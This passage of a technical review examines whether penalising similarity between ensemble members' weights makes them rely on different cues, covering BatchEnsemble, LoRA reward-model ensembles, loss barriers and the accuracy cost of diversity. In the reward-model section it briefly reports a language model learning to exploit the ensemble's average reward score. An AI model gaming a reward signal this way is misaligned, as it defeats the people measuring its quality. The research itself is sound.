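A reader of Armstrong's post doubted that a penalty was necessary, arguing that wanting diverse good classifiers is much like wanting a sample from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights that the data leave plausible. Google had used a huge amount of computing to draw such a sample accurately, and the reader took the results to show that networks trained from different random starts approximate one. On this view, if there are many equally good ways to classify an image, an ordinary ensemble should find a range of them.

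Fort and colleagues give the best support for this view. They found that networks from different random starts made clearly different predictions, while networks saved at different moments of a single run made similar ones. On unfamiliar pictures of house numbers, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with members' contributions summed instead of averaged, was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 within a run. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives much the same account of why ordinary ensembles work well.

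But a faithful sample contains each cue in proportion to its share of the posterior. If colour's share were 99 per cent, an ensemble of five networks would include some other cue about 5 per cent of the time, and an ensemble of 32 about 28 per cent of the time. So even if the reader is right about sampling, Armstrong would still usually get only colour classifiers. The reader also suggested erasing colour from one network's training pictures and shape from another's instead. That could work well, but only for someone who already knows which cues to erase.

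Fort and colleagues measured whether networks disagree, and networks can disagree without using different cues. They calculated how often two networks would give different answers if their mistakes were unrelated. For two networks that are each right 90 per cent of the time on ten classes, roughly the accuracy of their ResNet-20, the rate is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² × 8/9 ≈ 0.19

The independently trained networks stayed below this limit, so different mistakes alone could account for their disagreement. Their training photographs were also not completely ambiguous, unlike Armstrong's.

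Two colour classifiers can also draw the line between colours in different places. Suppose we measure fur colour from 0 for white to 1 for yellow-brown, and every training husky is below 0.2 and every training lion above 0.8. A classifier that switches from "husky" to "lion" at 0.25 and one that switches at 0.75 both get every training photograph right. On animals spread evenly across the colour range, they disagree half the time. A colour classifier and a shape classifier would also disagree half the time if colour and shape were unrelated and half the animals were lions.

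| Pair of classifiers | Disagreement, all colours | Disagreement, training colours with random shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (0.25) and colour (0.75) | 50% | 0% |
| Colour and shape | 50% | 50% |

Both pairs have the same disagreement rate on varied colours. Only the cue test in the last column distinguishes them. This test keeps the colours typical of the training set and randomises the shapes.

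Real networks limited to one kind of feature also disagree a good deal. Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021), in *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, trained some networks on pictures reduced to their edges, which mostly show shape. Others could combine information only from small patches, which mostly show texture. On one set of photographs, the correlation between which test pictures two networks got right was 0.52 for two edge networks from different random starts, and 0.21 for an edge network and a patch network.

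Given the accuracies that Jain and colleagues report, these correlations imply that exactly one of the two edge networks was right on about 24 per cent of the pictures, compared with about 39 per cent for the edge and patch networks. Networks that used different kinds of feature disagreed more, but those limited to the same kind still disagreed about three-fifths as often. Edges are a broad category, though, so the two edge networks may have relied on different edges.

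### The nearest thing to a direct test

No one appears to have published a test of a weight penalty on networks trained with completely correlated colour and shape. The closest experiment is by Yunis, who used the digit and vehicle pictures and forbade certain weight directions instead of penalising similarity.

Yunis trained a small network repeatedly, starting each round with new weights. After each round, a program found the three input directions that each weight matrix, except the final layer's, amplified most. It removed those directions from the weights and from every update in all later rounds. In the early rounds, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping a zero for a one produced an error rate of nearly 100 per cent. In later rounds, they came to rely on the vehicles, and swapping cars and trucks produced an error rate of more than 60 per cent. Training error stayed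 near zero throughout, but errors on new pictures increased.

When Yunis instead flattened the matrices into long vectors before removing the overlap, the networks made no significant use of the vehicles. Yunis attributes this to the fact that vectors with so many dimensions can be at right angles in trivial ways. Removing a direction from a matrix is a much stronger restriction, because no hidden unit in that layer can respond to it. In the first layer, this amounts to deleting part of the picture, and reordering the units does not restore it. The squared cosine penalty also compares flattened matrices, so the failure with flattened matrices is the more relevant result for Armstrong's proposal.

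Even the stronger method stopped working in a larger network. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet photographs, then froze them and trained a linear layer on their combined features to classify CIFAR-100. The ensemble with forbidden directions scored 30.4 per cent and one with ordinary random starts scored 29.8 per cent, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. Measured by CKA, the members' hidden layers were also about as similar to one another as those of the ordinary ensemble. Yunis suspects that the later networks relearned the same features in a different arrangement.

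## When does separating weights also separate behaviour?

For linear classifiers, we can work out exactly when different weights lead to different outputs. Suppose two of them have weights w and v, and give a picture x the totals w·x and v·x. Averaged over a set of pictures, the product of the two totals is

E[(w·x)(v·x)] = wᵀΣv, where Σ = E[xxᵀ]

Each diagonal entry of Σ is the average square of one input number, and each off-diagonal entry is the average product of two input numbers. If the totals average zero, as they do in the examples below, wᵀΣv is their covariance, and a value of zero means they are uncorrelated.

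Weights at right angles are guaranteed to give uncorrelated outputs only if Σ, the covariance matrix of the inputs, is a multiple of the identity matrix. If Σ = sI, the covariance of the outputs is wᵀΣv = s(w·v), which is zero whenever w and v are at right angles. No other Σ guarantees this. If w is 1 in position i and v is 1 in a different position j, with zeros elsewhere, then wᵀΣv = Σᵢⱼ, so every off-diagonal entry must be zero. If w is instead 1 in both positions, and v is 1 in position i and −1 in position j, then wᵀΣv = Σᵢᵢ − Σⱼⱼ, so the diagonal entries must be equal. The inputs must therefore be uncorrelated and equally variable, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

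In the earlier three-number pictures, w reads the colour of the left patch, v the colour of the right patch and u the shape of the muzzle. All three weight vectors are at right angles to one another, but the outputs behave differently on different sets of pictures:

| Pictures | Two colour classifiers, wᵀΣv | Colour and muzzle, wᵀΣu |
|---|---|---|
| Training lions and huskies | 1 | 1 |
| Single-coloured animals, with shape independent of colour | 1 | 0 |
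| Left colour, right colour and shape all independent | 0 | 0 |

These outputs are all 1 or −1, so a value of 1 means the classifiers always agree and a value of 0 means they disagree half the time. Only the last row meets the condition. Even there, training with a penalty could still produce the two colour classifiers, because each patch now counts as a separate cue.

### One number for each cue

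The penalty works much better if the input has just one number for colour, *c*, and one for muzzle shape, *m*. Any linear classifier that fits the training animals then has weights proportional to (*a*, 1 − *a*). When colour and shape conflict, it follows colour if *a* is above ½ and shape if *a* is below ½. Let a second classifier have weights proportional to (*b*, 1 − *b*). The two weight vectors are at right angles exactly when

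(2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1) = −1

One bracket must be positive and the other negative, so one classifier follows colour and the other follows shape. Two colour classifiers can't satisfy the squared cosine penalty here.

An engineer might try to create this situation by whitening a network's features, which means rotating and rescaling them until Σ is the identity. The training set alone isn't enough for this when colour and muzzle are completely correlated, because the difference *c* − *m* is then always zero and whitening would have to divide by zero. The engineer would also need pictures in which colour and muzzle disagree.

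Something similar holds for networks that start from the same weights and move only a little. If g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, a small change δ in the weights changes the output by about g(x)·δ. The matrix E[g(x)g(x)ᵀ] then determines the approximate mean squared change in output. With a million weights, one output and 10,000 pictures, at least 990,000 independent directions have no effect on the outputs for those pictures, to this approximation. Training can reduce the similarity penalty by moving the weights along any of these directions. With fewer trainable weights, there should be fewer ways to make the weights differ without changing the outputs.

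### Members with few weights of their own

BatchEnsemble, the design in which WeightCos had its one success, gives each member very few weights of its own. As Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, describe it, all members share a matrix W in each layer. Member k has only an input vector rₖ, an output vector sₖ and an optional bias bₖ. For an input z, its layer computes

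φ[(Wᵀ(z ∘ rₖ)) ∘ sₖ + bₖ]

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and φ is the activation function. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each member adds 1,024 weights, apart from the bias, instead of 262,144.

The success was in calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. To measure calibration error, Mehrtens and colleagues sorted the predictions into 100 groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is 90 per cent confident in a group of predictions and gets 80 per cent of them right, the gap is 0.1.

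| Photographs | Calibration error, no penalty | Calibration error, WeightCos | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, WeightCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.285 | 0.182 | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.645 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.093 | 0.075 | 0.259 | 0.265 |
| SVHN | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| SVHN, corrupted | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.867 |

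The fall from 0.097 to 0.022 is much larger than the variation between runs, but the drop in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs is within that variation.

Calibration can improve without the members behaving differently, though, since even a single network can become better calibrated just by becoming less confident. Mehrtens and colleagues compared the members' predictions only in the TreeNet, so we don't know whether WeightCos separated the BatchEnsemble members' predictions. Without any penalty, the five-member BatchEnsemble also had an unusually high calibration error, about twice the 0.046 of the two-member version. Four penalties on the members' outputs reduced the five-member error too, to between 0.032 and 0.072.

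Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble members can't easily be reparametrised, and that separating their weights therefore has to change what they compute. This is partly right. A member can't reorder its hidden units, because the shared matrix fixes their order. But with ReLU, it can still rescale them without changing its output, for example by multiplying one entry of sₖ and the matching bias by ten, then dividing the matching entry of the next layer's rₖ by ten.

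Reversing the sign of every entry in both rₖ and sₖ also leaves a member's outputs unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. Suppose two members are identical, and we reverse these signs in half of one member's layers. If its own weights in those layers have the same norm as its own weights in the other layers, and we ignore the biases, the two members' own weights are now at right angles, but their outputs are still the same. It would be hard to reach this arrangement gradually in training, since the weights would have to pass through zero. But BatchEnsembles often start from random signs, so different members can have different sign patterns from the beginning.

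In the closest follow-up, Blørstad and colleagues tried orthogonal starting values and an orthogonality penalty on the members' own vectors, for tasks such as predicting income from census data and forecasting electricity production. Neither did better than random signs. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because their ordinary BatchEnsembles already estimated uncertainty about as well as full ensembles, which left little to improve. They suspect that it is harder to make members differ in image networks, which reuse the same weights across the picture, but note that this doesn't explain a poor result others got with a plain network on handwritten digits.

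### Low-rank adapters

LoRA adapters also give members few weights of their own. The network uses only the product BA of an adapter's two thin matrices, and many pairs of factors give the same product. For any invertible square matrix G of the right size,

(BG⁻¹)(GA) = BA

Take an adapter in which A has rows a₁ and a₂, and B has columns b₁ and b₂. The product is b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ. Now replace the rows of A with a₂ and −a₁, and the columns of B with b₂ and −b₁. The product stays the same, because the two minus signs cancel. But the old and new versions of A, flattened into vectors, have the dot product

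a₁·a₂ − a₂·a₁ = 0

and the same is true of B. A squared cosine penalty on the factors would give this pair of identical adapters a perfect score.

A penalty should therefore compare the products. This takes little computation, because the dot product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ equals the trace of (B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ), and for adapters of rank 8 both bracketed matrices are 8 × 8. Comparing products removes the ambiguity in the factors, but the covariance condition still applies. For layer inputs z with Σ = E[zzᵀ], the average dot product of the two adapters' outputs is the trace of B₁ᵀB₂A₂ΣA₁ᵀ. This is proportional to the dot product of B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ for all adapters only if Σ is a multiple of the identity.

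*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a penalty on A alone. Its ensembles consisted of reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. If one member scores a bad answer too highly, the others might expose the mistake by disagreeing with it.

They stack the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix and reward a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio is larger when the rows point in many different directions. The 90-degree trick doesn't increase it, since mixing the rows of A produces no new directions. For two members that each have two perpendicular rows of length 1, the ratio is 1.41 when the members share the same rows, still 1.41 when one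 member mixes them as above, and 2 when all four rows are perpendicular.

Unused rows can raise the ratio without changing what the adapters compute. If b₂ is zero in both members, a₂ has no effect on either product, yet turning one member's a₂ in a new direction raises the ratio from 1.41 to 1.71. The penalty may also have had little to correct, because the A matrices start at random, with rows that are already nearly perpendicular.

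Zhai and colleagues trained five members on each of two language models and tested how often the ensemble preferred the better of two answers:

| Base model | Accuracy, ordinary adapters | Accuracy, diverse adapters | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-330M | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.480 | 0.481 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.710 | 0.720 | 0.496 | 0.485 |

There was no gain on the smaller model and a gain of about 0.01 on the larger one, where the calibration error remained very high. The results were more encouraging when the reward models were used to train another language model. As that model moved away from its starting point, the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly and then stopped distinguishing good answers from those of an over-trained model, while the diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually. Diversity alone did not prevent over-training,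 because the language model still learned to exploit the average score until the researchers also subtracted a term for uncertainty.

Later work on adapters has had clearer success with other sources of diversity. *POETS* (2026) reports that raising the rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased the Jensen-Shannon divergence between members, and that randomly reweighting the training examples for each member was a key source of diversity. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), which uses agricultural images, adapter ensembles were less diverse than ensembles of full networks under plain training. Randomly altering the training images made both kinds more diverse. With these alterations and a learning-rate schedule, the adapter ensembles came close to the full networks in diversity, and their members disagreed more by one measure, mutual information.

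*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) confirms that ensemble members differ much less when they share most of their training history. It also calls one penalty pointless because the penalty increased the ensemble's uncertainty mainly by making the individual members worse.

### Unequal lengths in game-playing ensembles

Sheikh and Bölöni's reinforcement-learning results look much more favourable than any from classifiers. Their penalties are smaller when the networks' weight vectors differ more in length. The ensemble averages its networks' estimates of future reward, or takes the lowest, to set the target for further training.

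In the game Pixelcopter, the best penalised agents eventually earned at least twice the reward of the other methods, and in Asterix at least 50 per cent more than the unpenalised ensembles. In Catcher, they reached the best possible score and stayed there after about two million training steps. An unpenalised ensemble peaked after 3.5 million steps and then declined.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of the penalties. For each game and type of ensemble, the main graphs show only the best of five penalties, and Sheikh and Bölöni chose that penalty's strength from four values. With so many options, the penalised agents are more likely to look better by chance. Still, chance probably can't explain a doubling of the reward.

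The link to behaviour is less certain. In one agent with two networks, trained without the similarity penalty, reward was relatively high at two moments when the networks' hidden layers were dissimilar by CKA, and low at two moments when they were very similar. Four moments from one agent's training are too few to show that dissimilarity caused the higher reward.

Sheikh and Bölöni also plotted the last hidden layers of the trained networks on a two-dimensional map that places similar activity close together. The points formed distinct clusters with a penalty but showed no obvious pattern without one. A difference in scale could also produce such clusters. If one network's activity were three times as strong as another's, the map might separate them even if both detected the same things.

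In reinforcement learning, the penalty can also improve results in a way that it can't for an ordinary classifier. The networks help to set one another's training targets, so a small change to the weights can alter everything the agent learns afterwards. The penalty might improve scores by stabilising this process, even if the networks don't learn different strategies.

### Two networks at the ends of a line

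The best case for a weight penalty in image classification comes from Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*. They trained a whole line of networks at once. The program starts with two weight vectors, ω₁ and ω₂, and for each batch of photographs picks a random number α between 0 and 1. It then runs the network with weights

(1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

and uses its loss to update both ends. The joint loss also includes β cos²(ω₁, ω₂), the squared cosine penalty with strength β. Wortsman and colleagues chose the cosine over distance because many image networks can grow their weights without changing their outputs.

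Every batch moves the two ends in the same direction, though by different amounts, so the penalty has similarity to remove. On ImageNet, the ends finished 40 apart without a penalty and about 127 apart with β = 1, compared with about 173 for separately trained networks. The penalised ends also differed more in the class probabilities they gave for test photographs.

An ensemble of two networks from near opposite ends of a line trained with the penalty came close to, matched or beat an ensemble of two separately trained networks, using about as much compute as training one network. Pairs from lines trained without the penalty did not combine as well. On ImageNet, networks at different points on a line could be equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differ in accuracy on photographs with added snow or altered contrast.

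The penalty probably succeeds here because training requires every network on the line to perform well. A high loss barrier usually separates a network from a copy with its units shuffled, so shuffling can't satisfy both terms of the loss. This setting matters more than the starting weights. When both ends of the line began from identical weights, they separated almost as far, because α gives them updates of different sizes. The same penalty gave no improvement when Wortsman and colleagues applied it to networks saved at different points in a single training run.

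Experiments on fine-tuned networks give some independent evidence that the distance between two networks' weights can indicate how differently they behave, when the weights are already comparable. Rojas and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling*, repeatedly fine-tuned sets of 40 networks from one starting point and chose which to average into a single network. Choosing candidates by their distance from the current average worked about as well as choosing them by how few errors they shared with it.

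No penalty acted on those distances during training. The networks moved apart because their training settings and random choices differed, so the distance was a by-product of learning different things. A penalty that rewards distance directly can push networks apart without making them learn different things.

### Barriers instead of distance

None of these experiments tested which cues the networks used. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* and found a connection between the cues networks use and loss barriers. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to a picture leave the performance of both unaffected. For example, two networks that ignore the background are similar in that respect, even if they make different mistakes.

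In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the box's position indicated the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it used the photograph. The researchers could connect a network of each kind by a curved path through weight space along which the loss stayed low, but not by a straight one, even after reordering one network's units to match the other's.

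Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Lubana and colleagues further trained a network that relied on the box, using photographs without boxes. With a small learning rate, the network usually stayed connected to the original by a straight path without a barrier, and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. They conjecture that if no reordering or other symmetry can remove the barrier between two networks, the networks must use different mechanisms.

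This led them to penalise the absence of a loss barrier between the old and new weights. The penalty pushes the loss at points in between, mostly near the middle, towards a fixed high value. A separate invariance term brings each class's average features for pictures with the cue closer to its average features for pictures without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on 2,500 labelled pictures without the cue, which was present in 80 per cent of the original training pictures. The "dominoes" are CIFAR-10 photographs joined to pictures of clothing that indicate the class.

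| Pictures and training | Cue absent | Cue correct | Cue random | Photograph random, cue correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box: ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Box: barrier and invariance | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| Box: invariance only | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| Box: barrier only | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Dominoes: barrier and invariance | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |
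| Dominoes: barrier only | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.9 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network's predictions still followed the box when the photograph was wrong. Adding both the barrier and invariance terms almost completely removed this dependence on the box. Most of this reduction came from the barrier, since with the invariance term alone the network still performed clearly better when the box was correct.

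A penalty that rewards only a difference can greatly change a network's behaviour without teaching it to ignore a cue. On the dominoes, with the barrier alone, accuracy fell from 71.3 to 20.1 per cent when the correct clothing was present. Lubana and colleagues explain that a network can create a barrier by treating the cue as evidence against the class it used to indicate. However, random clothing was almost as harmful, so the network may have reacted badly to any clothing. In either case, it had not learned to ignore the clothing.

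A barrier is also an imperfect sign that networks use different cues, because networks of standard width can still have a barrier between them after matching. Conversely, Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that networks using different cues may have no barrier between them if the cues are similarly simple, as with the linear colour and muzzle classifiers.

If their usual pattern holds, training along a line could also exclude a pair of networks that relies on colour at one end and a much more complex shape cue at the other, because Wortsman and colleagues require every network between the ends to work.

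Unlike a weight penalty, the barrier method has to run pictures through the intermediate networks and needs labelled pictures in which the unwanted cue is missing. Armstrong's lion and husky examples include no such pictures.

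## How much accuracy does enforced difference cost?

Without a penalty, each member of an ensemble settles near the weights where its own classification loss is lowest. A penalty can only move it to weights that fit the training labels no better. For exact minima, this follows from the two inequalities used earlier for Kim's experts. At these minima, a stronger penalty never raises the similarity, so by the first inequality it never lowers the total classification loss.

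In the earlier example of a loss with curvature *h*, the penalty moves a member a distance λ/*h* from its best weights and raises the member's own loss by λ²/(2*h*). Doubling λ doubles the distance and quadruples the increase in loss. But moving the weights in a direction where the loss is flat doesn't raise it, and rescaling a hidden unit is one such move. How much the penalty raises the loss therefore depends on whether training can satisfy it by moving in flat directions.

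### When errors cancel

An ensemble that averages its members' predictions can come out ahead even though each member has got worse, provided their errors cancel. For squared error, Krogh and Vedelsby worked out the exact balance in 1994. If M members predict f₁, f₂ and so on for a target y, and f̄ is their average, then

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

In words, the ensemble's error is the average member error minus the diversity, where diversity means the members' spread around their own average. Here are three pairs of predictions for a target of 1:

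| Predictions | Average member error | Diversity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The second pair is the first pair pushed further apart. This raises both diversity and member error by 0.04, so the ensemble is no more accurate. The third pair does better because its errors fall on opposite sides of the target, which moves the average to the target.

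The formula guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as its average member. It can do worse than its best member, as in the second row, where one prediction is exactly right. For Armstrong's purpose, a person picks one candidate and gets that candidate's error, with no diversity to subtract from it.

### Why classification needs more care

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that this formula holds only for squared error with plain averaging, though people often cite it as the reason all ensembles work. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Wood and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, in which the expected loss equals average bias plus average variance minus diversity, but it requires combining the members' probabilities by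 a normalised geometric mean instead of an ordinary average. They conclude that diversity has to be traded off against bias and variance, and that maximising it is a mistake.

With majority votes, diversity can hurt. Suppose three members vote and one dissents. If the dissenter is wrong, the average member error is 1/3 and the vote's error is 0. If the dissenter is right, the average member error is 2/3 and the vote's error is 1. The members disagree equally in both cases, so whether the disagreement helps depends only on the label.

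Most ensembles of neural networks take the arithmetic mean of their members' probabilities. We can still define their diversity as the average member loss minus the ensemble's loss. This difference is called the Jensen gap and is never negative. The next table shows the gap for two members, based on the probability each assigns to the right class.

| Probabilities of the right class | Average member loss | Jensen gap | Ensemble loss |
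|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.117 | 0.006 | 0.111 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 and 0.90 | 0.857 | 0.259 | 0.598 |

Making two members' predictions differ can help the ensemble when both are unsure, even though the members get worse on average. If both are already confident and right, neither can give the correct answer much more probability, so their predictions can differ substantially only if one moves towards a wrong answer.

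### Large networks lose where small ones gain

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) give this asymmetry as the main explanation for a large set of discouraging results in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles, mostly with four members each, on four sets of photographs. Some ensembles used small networks, such as ResNet-8, and others used large ones, such as ResNet-18. During training they rewarded or penalised differences between the members' predictions, using four measures of difference and varying the strength of the reward or penalty. They counted accuracy as changed only if it was more than two standard errors from the ordinary ensemble's accuracy.

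Rewarding difference improved 73 per cent of 86 small-network ensembles. With large networks, it harmed 61 per cent of 134 ensembles, had no clear effect on 29 per cent, and improved the remaining tenth or so. Some of the harmed ensembles did worse than a single ordinary network.

Penalising difference, so that the members became more alike, harmed 56 per cent of 82 small-network ensembles. But 74 per cent of 149 large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. These percentages combine results from weak and strong penalties, so a single well-chosen penalty strength may still give a gain.

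Abe and colleagues found that the reward increased disagreement mostly on test photographs that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly. The reward can't target only the mistakes, because a training program with a list of the wrong test answers would just correct them. Large networks classify most photographs correctly and with high confidence, so the reward can reduce their accuracy the most.

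Two further experiments support this account. Large networks that predict unbounded numbers could benefit from added diversity, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Added diversity did less harm to classifiers trained with a loss that discourages confidence.

Combining different network designs can also add diversity without directly reducing accuracy. Abe and colleagues found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than uniform ones when their members were equally good. However, the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. By contrast, among random forests, which combine many decision trees, the most diverse forest was the best.

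Abe and colleagues did not test penalties on weights, and the effect on accuracy is unsettled even for penalties on predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says that researchers still debate whether explicit diversity terms are needed and whether they benefit large models.

### What a successful penalty should cost

The same trends appeared on CIFAR10.1, a test set that differs somewhat from the CIFAR-10 training photographs. But the shift is mild, and it doesn't set one cue against another, as a photograph of a white lion on snow would.

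For Armstrong's purpose, some loss of ordinary accuracy may be a sign of success. In the collages of Teney and colleagues, a network could reach 99.7 per cent using the digit but only 68.7 per cent using the CIFAR-10 photograph. If a penalty made one member use the photograph instead of the digit, its accuracy would fall by 31 points on ordinary test collages, where all four blocks agree. This would look like a failure if only ordinary accuracy were measured. But on collages where only the photograph predicts the label, the member's accuracy would rise from about 50 per cent to 68.7.

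Enforced difference should reduce accuracy much less when the cues are equally easy to learn. The loss is also in the individual member's accuracy, and averaging that member with a digit classifier might hide the loss or spread it to the whole ensemble. A useful test would therefore report each member's accuracy on both kinds of data.

### Diversity that cancels out

*Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles were less accurate on ImageNet when trained as a single large model, with one loss on the average prediction, than when their members were trained independently. Joint training therefore did not avoid the trade-off in these tests, even though it let the members specialise in whatever way made the average most accurate. The tests covered eight kinds of network, with between three and ten members, and joint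 training lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.10 per cent when trained independently and 62.74 per cent when trained jointly.

The two methods are the ends of a scale. Jeffares and colleagues write the training loss as

average member loss − β × diversity

where β = 0 is independent training and β = 1 is joint training. At β = 1, the members can increase their diversity without making the predictions any more useful. Take two members that both predict 0.8 for a target of 1, subtract 5 from one prediction and add 5 to the other. The average is still 0.8. The average member error rises from 0.04 to 25.04 and the diversity from 0 to 25, so the joint loss stays at 0.04. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion, although it needs no coordination beyond an ordinary training program following its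 gradient.

When β is below 1, the offsets increase the loss. In the example, they would add 25(1 − β), or 2.5 at β = 0.9. When β is above 1, larger offsets always lower the loss, so it can fall without limit, much as it can with a penalty on the squared distance between weights.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for such offsets in small networks that predicted numbers from tables of data:

- Diversity on test data stayed low for most values of β, then rose steeply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error.
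- Subtracting each member's constant offset typically removed about half the diversity at β = 1, without changing the ensemble's predictions.
- Dropping a random 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the members did little harm at most settings, but greatly increased the error near β = 1, because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled.

The evidence for classifiers is less direct, because these three tests used numerical predictions and probabilities can't move by 5. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training widened the gap between training loss and test loss, as one would expect if the members' apparent differences on the training photographs were of little use elsewhere. The members also performed poorly by themselves, so they would be bad candidates to offer a person.

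One of the four measures that Abe and colleagues used turns out to be the same loss under another name. With their sign reversed to match β, their results for three ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet were:

| β | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (difference penalised) | 71.37 |
| 0 | 71.49 |
| 0.5 | 71.10 |
| 0.9 | 70.16 |

Abe and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their ImageNet runs, so the smallest of these differences may be due to chance. Raising the reward for diversity from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, while Jeffares and colleagues lost 5.4 points with the same kind of network at β = 1. The two groups trained their networks differently, but the larger loss at β = 1 fits the arithmetic above, in which offsets go unpenalised only at the end of the scale. Jeffares and colleagues also found that intermediate values sometimes gave the lowest test loss in simple image networks,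 so a moderate reward for diversity is not always harmful.

### Penalties on weights and on predictions

Mehrtens and colleagues tested WeightCos alongside several penalties on predictions, which allows a comparison of costs. One of the others was negative correlation, an older method that rewards members for making errors in opposite directions. For the members' probability vectors yᵢ and their average ȳ, the reward is

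−Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ (yⱼ − ȳ)

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the inner sum is −(yᵢ − ȳ), and the expression reduces to Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖². This is the diversity term from the squared-error formula multiplied by the number of members. It applies to the training photographs, where every member should give the same answer.

The table shows results for five separate networks trained on CIFAR-100.

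| Penalty | Where it demands a difference | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.726 | 0.300 |
| WeightCos | weights | 0.726 | 0.303 |
| Negative correlation | all class probabilities, training photographs | 0.623 | 0.267 |
| χ² distance | all class probabilities, training photographs | 0.717 | 0.308 |
| ADP | probabilities of the wrong classes, training photographs | 0.719 | 0.308 |
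| Sample Diversity | outputs on random noise | 0.708 | 0.306 |

Negative correlation lowered accuracy by ten points while WeightCos did not lower it, but this gap is larger than usual. Mehrtens and colleagues kept the strength of the negative correlation penalty at 0.00001 because larger values made training unstable. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. In the TreeNet trained on CIFAR-10, it also made the members' predictions more similar than they were without a penalty, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and made the average prediction less certain. The ten-point drop may therefore reflect the difficulty of training with this penalty, and may have come with little added diversity.

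The other three penalties on predictions give a fairer comparison. They lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.8 points on ordinary photographs and raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 points on corrupted ones. Calibration followed the same pattern with ADP, whose calibration error rose from 0.055 to 0.128 on ordinary photographs and fell from 0.058 to 0.032 on corrupted ones. The loss of accuracy also seems to depend on the number of members. In a TreeNet on CIFAR-100, Sample Diversity lowered accuracy by 0.9 points with five members and 0.2 with twenty.

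### Is a weight penalty cheap because it changes nothing?

One possible reason WeightCos did not reduce accuracy is that training satisfied the penalty by reparametrising the networks, which left their behaviour unchanged. The TreeNet results are consistent with this explanation, since the members' top answers differed no more often with the penalty than without it, but they are also consistent with at least three others.

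The penalty may have been too weak. Mehrtens and colleagues list the penalty strengths they used for Sample Diversity, χ² distance and negative correlation, but not for WeightCos. When two members' weight vectors are nearly at right angles, the size of the WeightCos gradient on each vector is about 2λ divided by that vector's length, so the penalty also weakens as the weights grow.

The penalty may have had nothing to correct, because separately trained networks usually have weights nearly at right angles already. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* also found low weight similarity and substantial disagreement on handwritten digits between ordinary ensemble members trained without a penalty.

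The members may instead have moved to different, equally accurate solutions. In that case the penalty would do little harm to accuracy for the reason Armstrong hoped, though in the TreeNet the unchanged top answers are evidence against this explanation.

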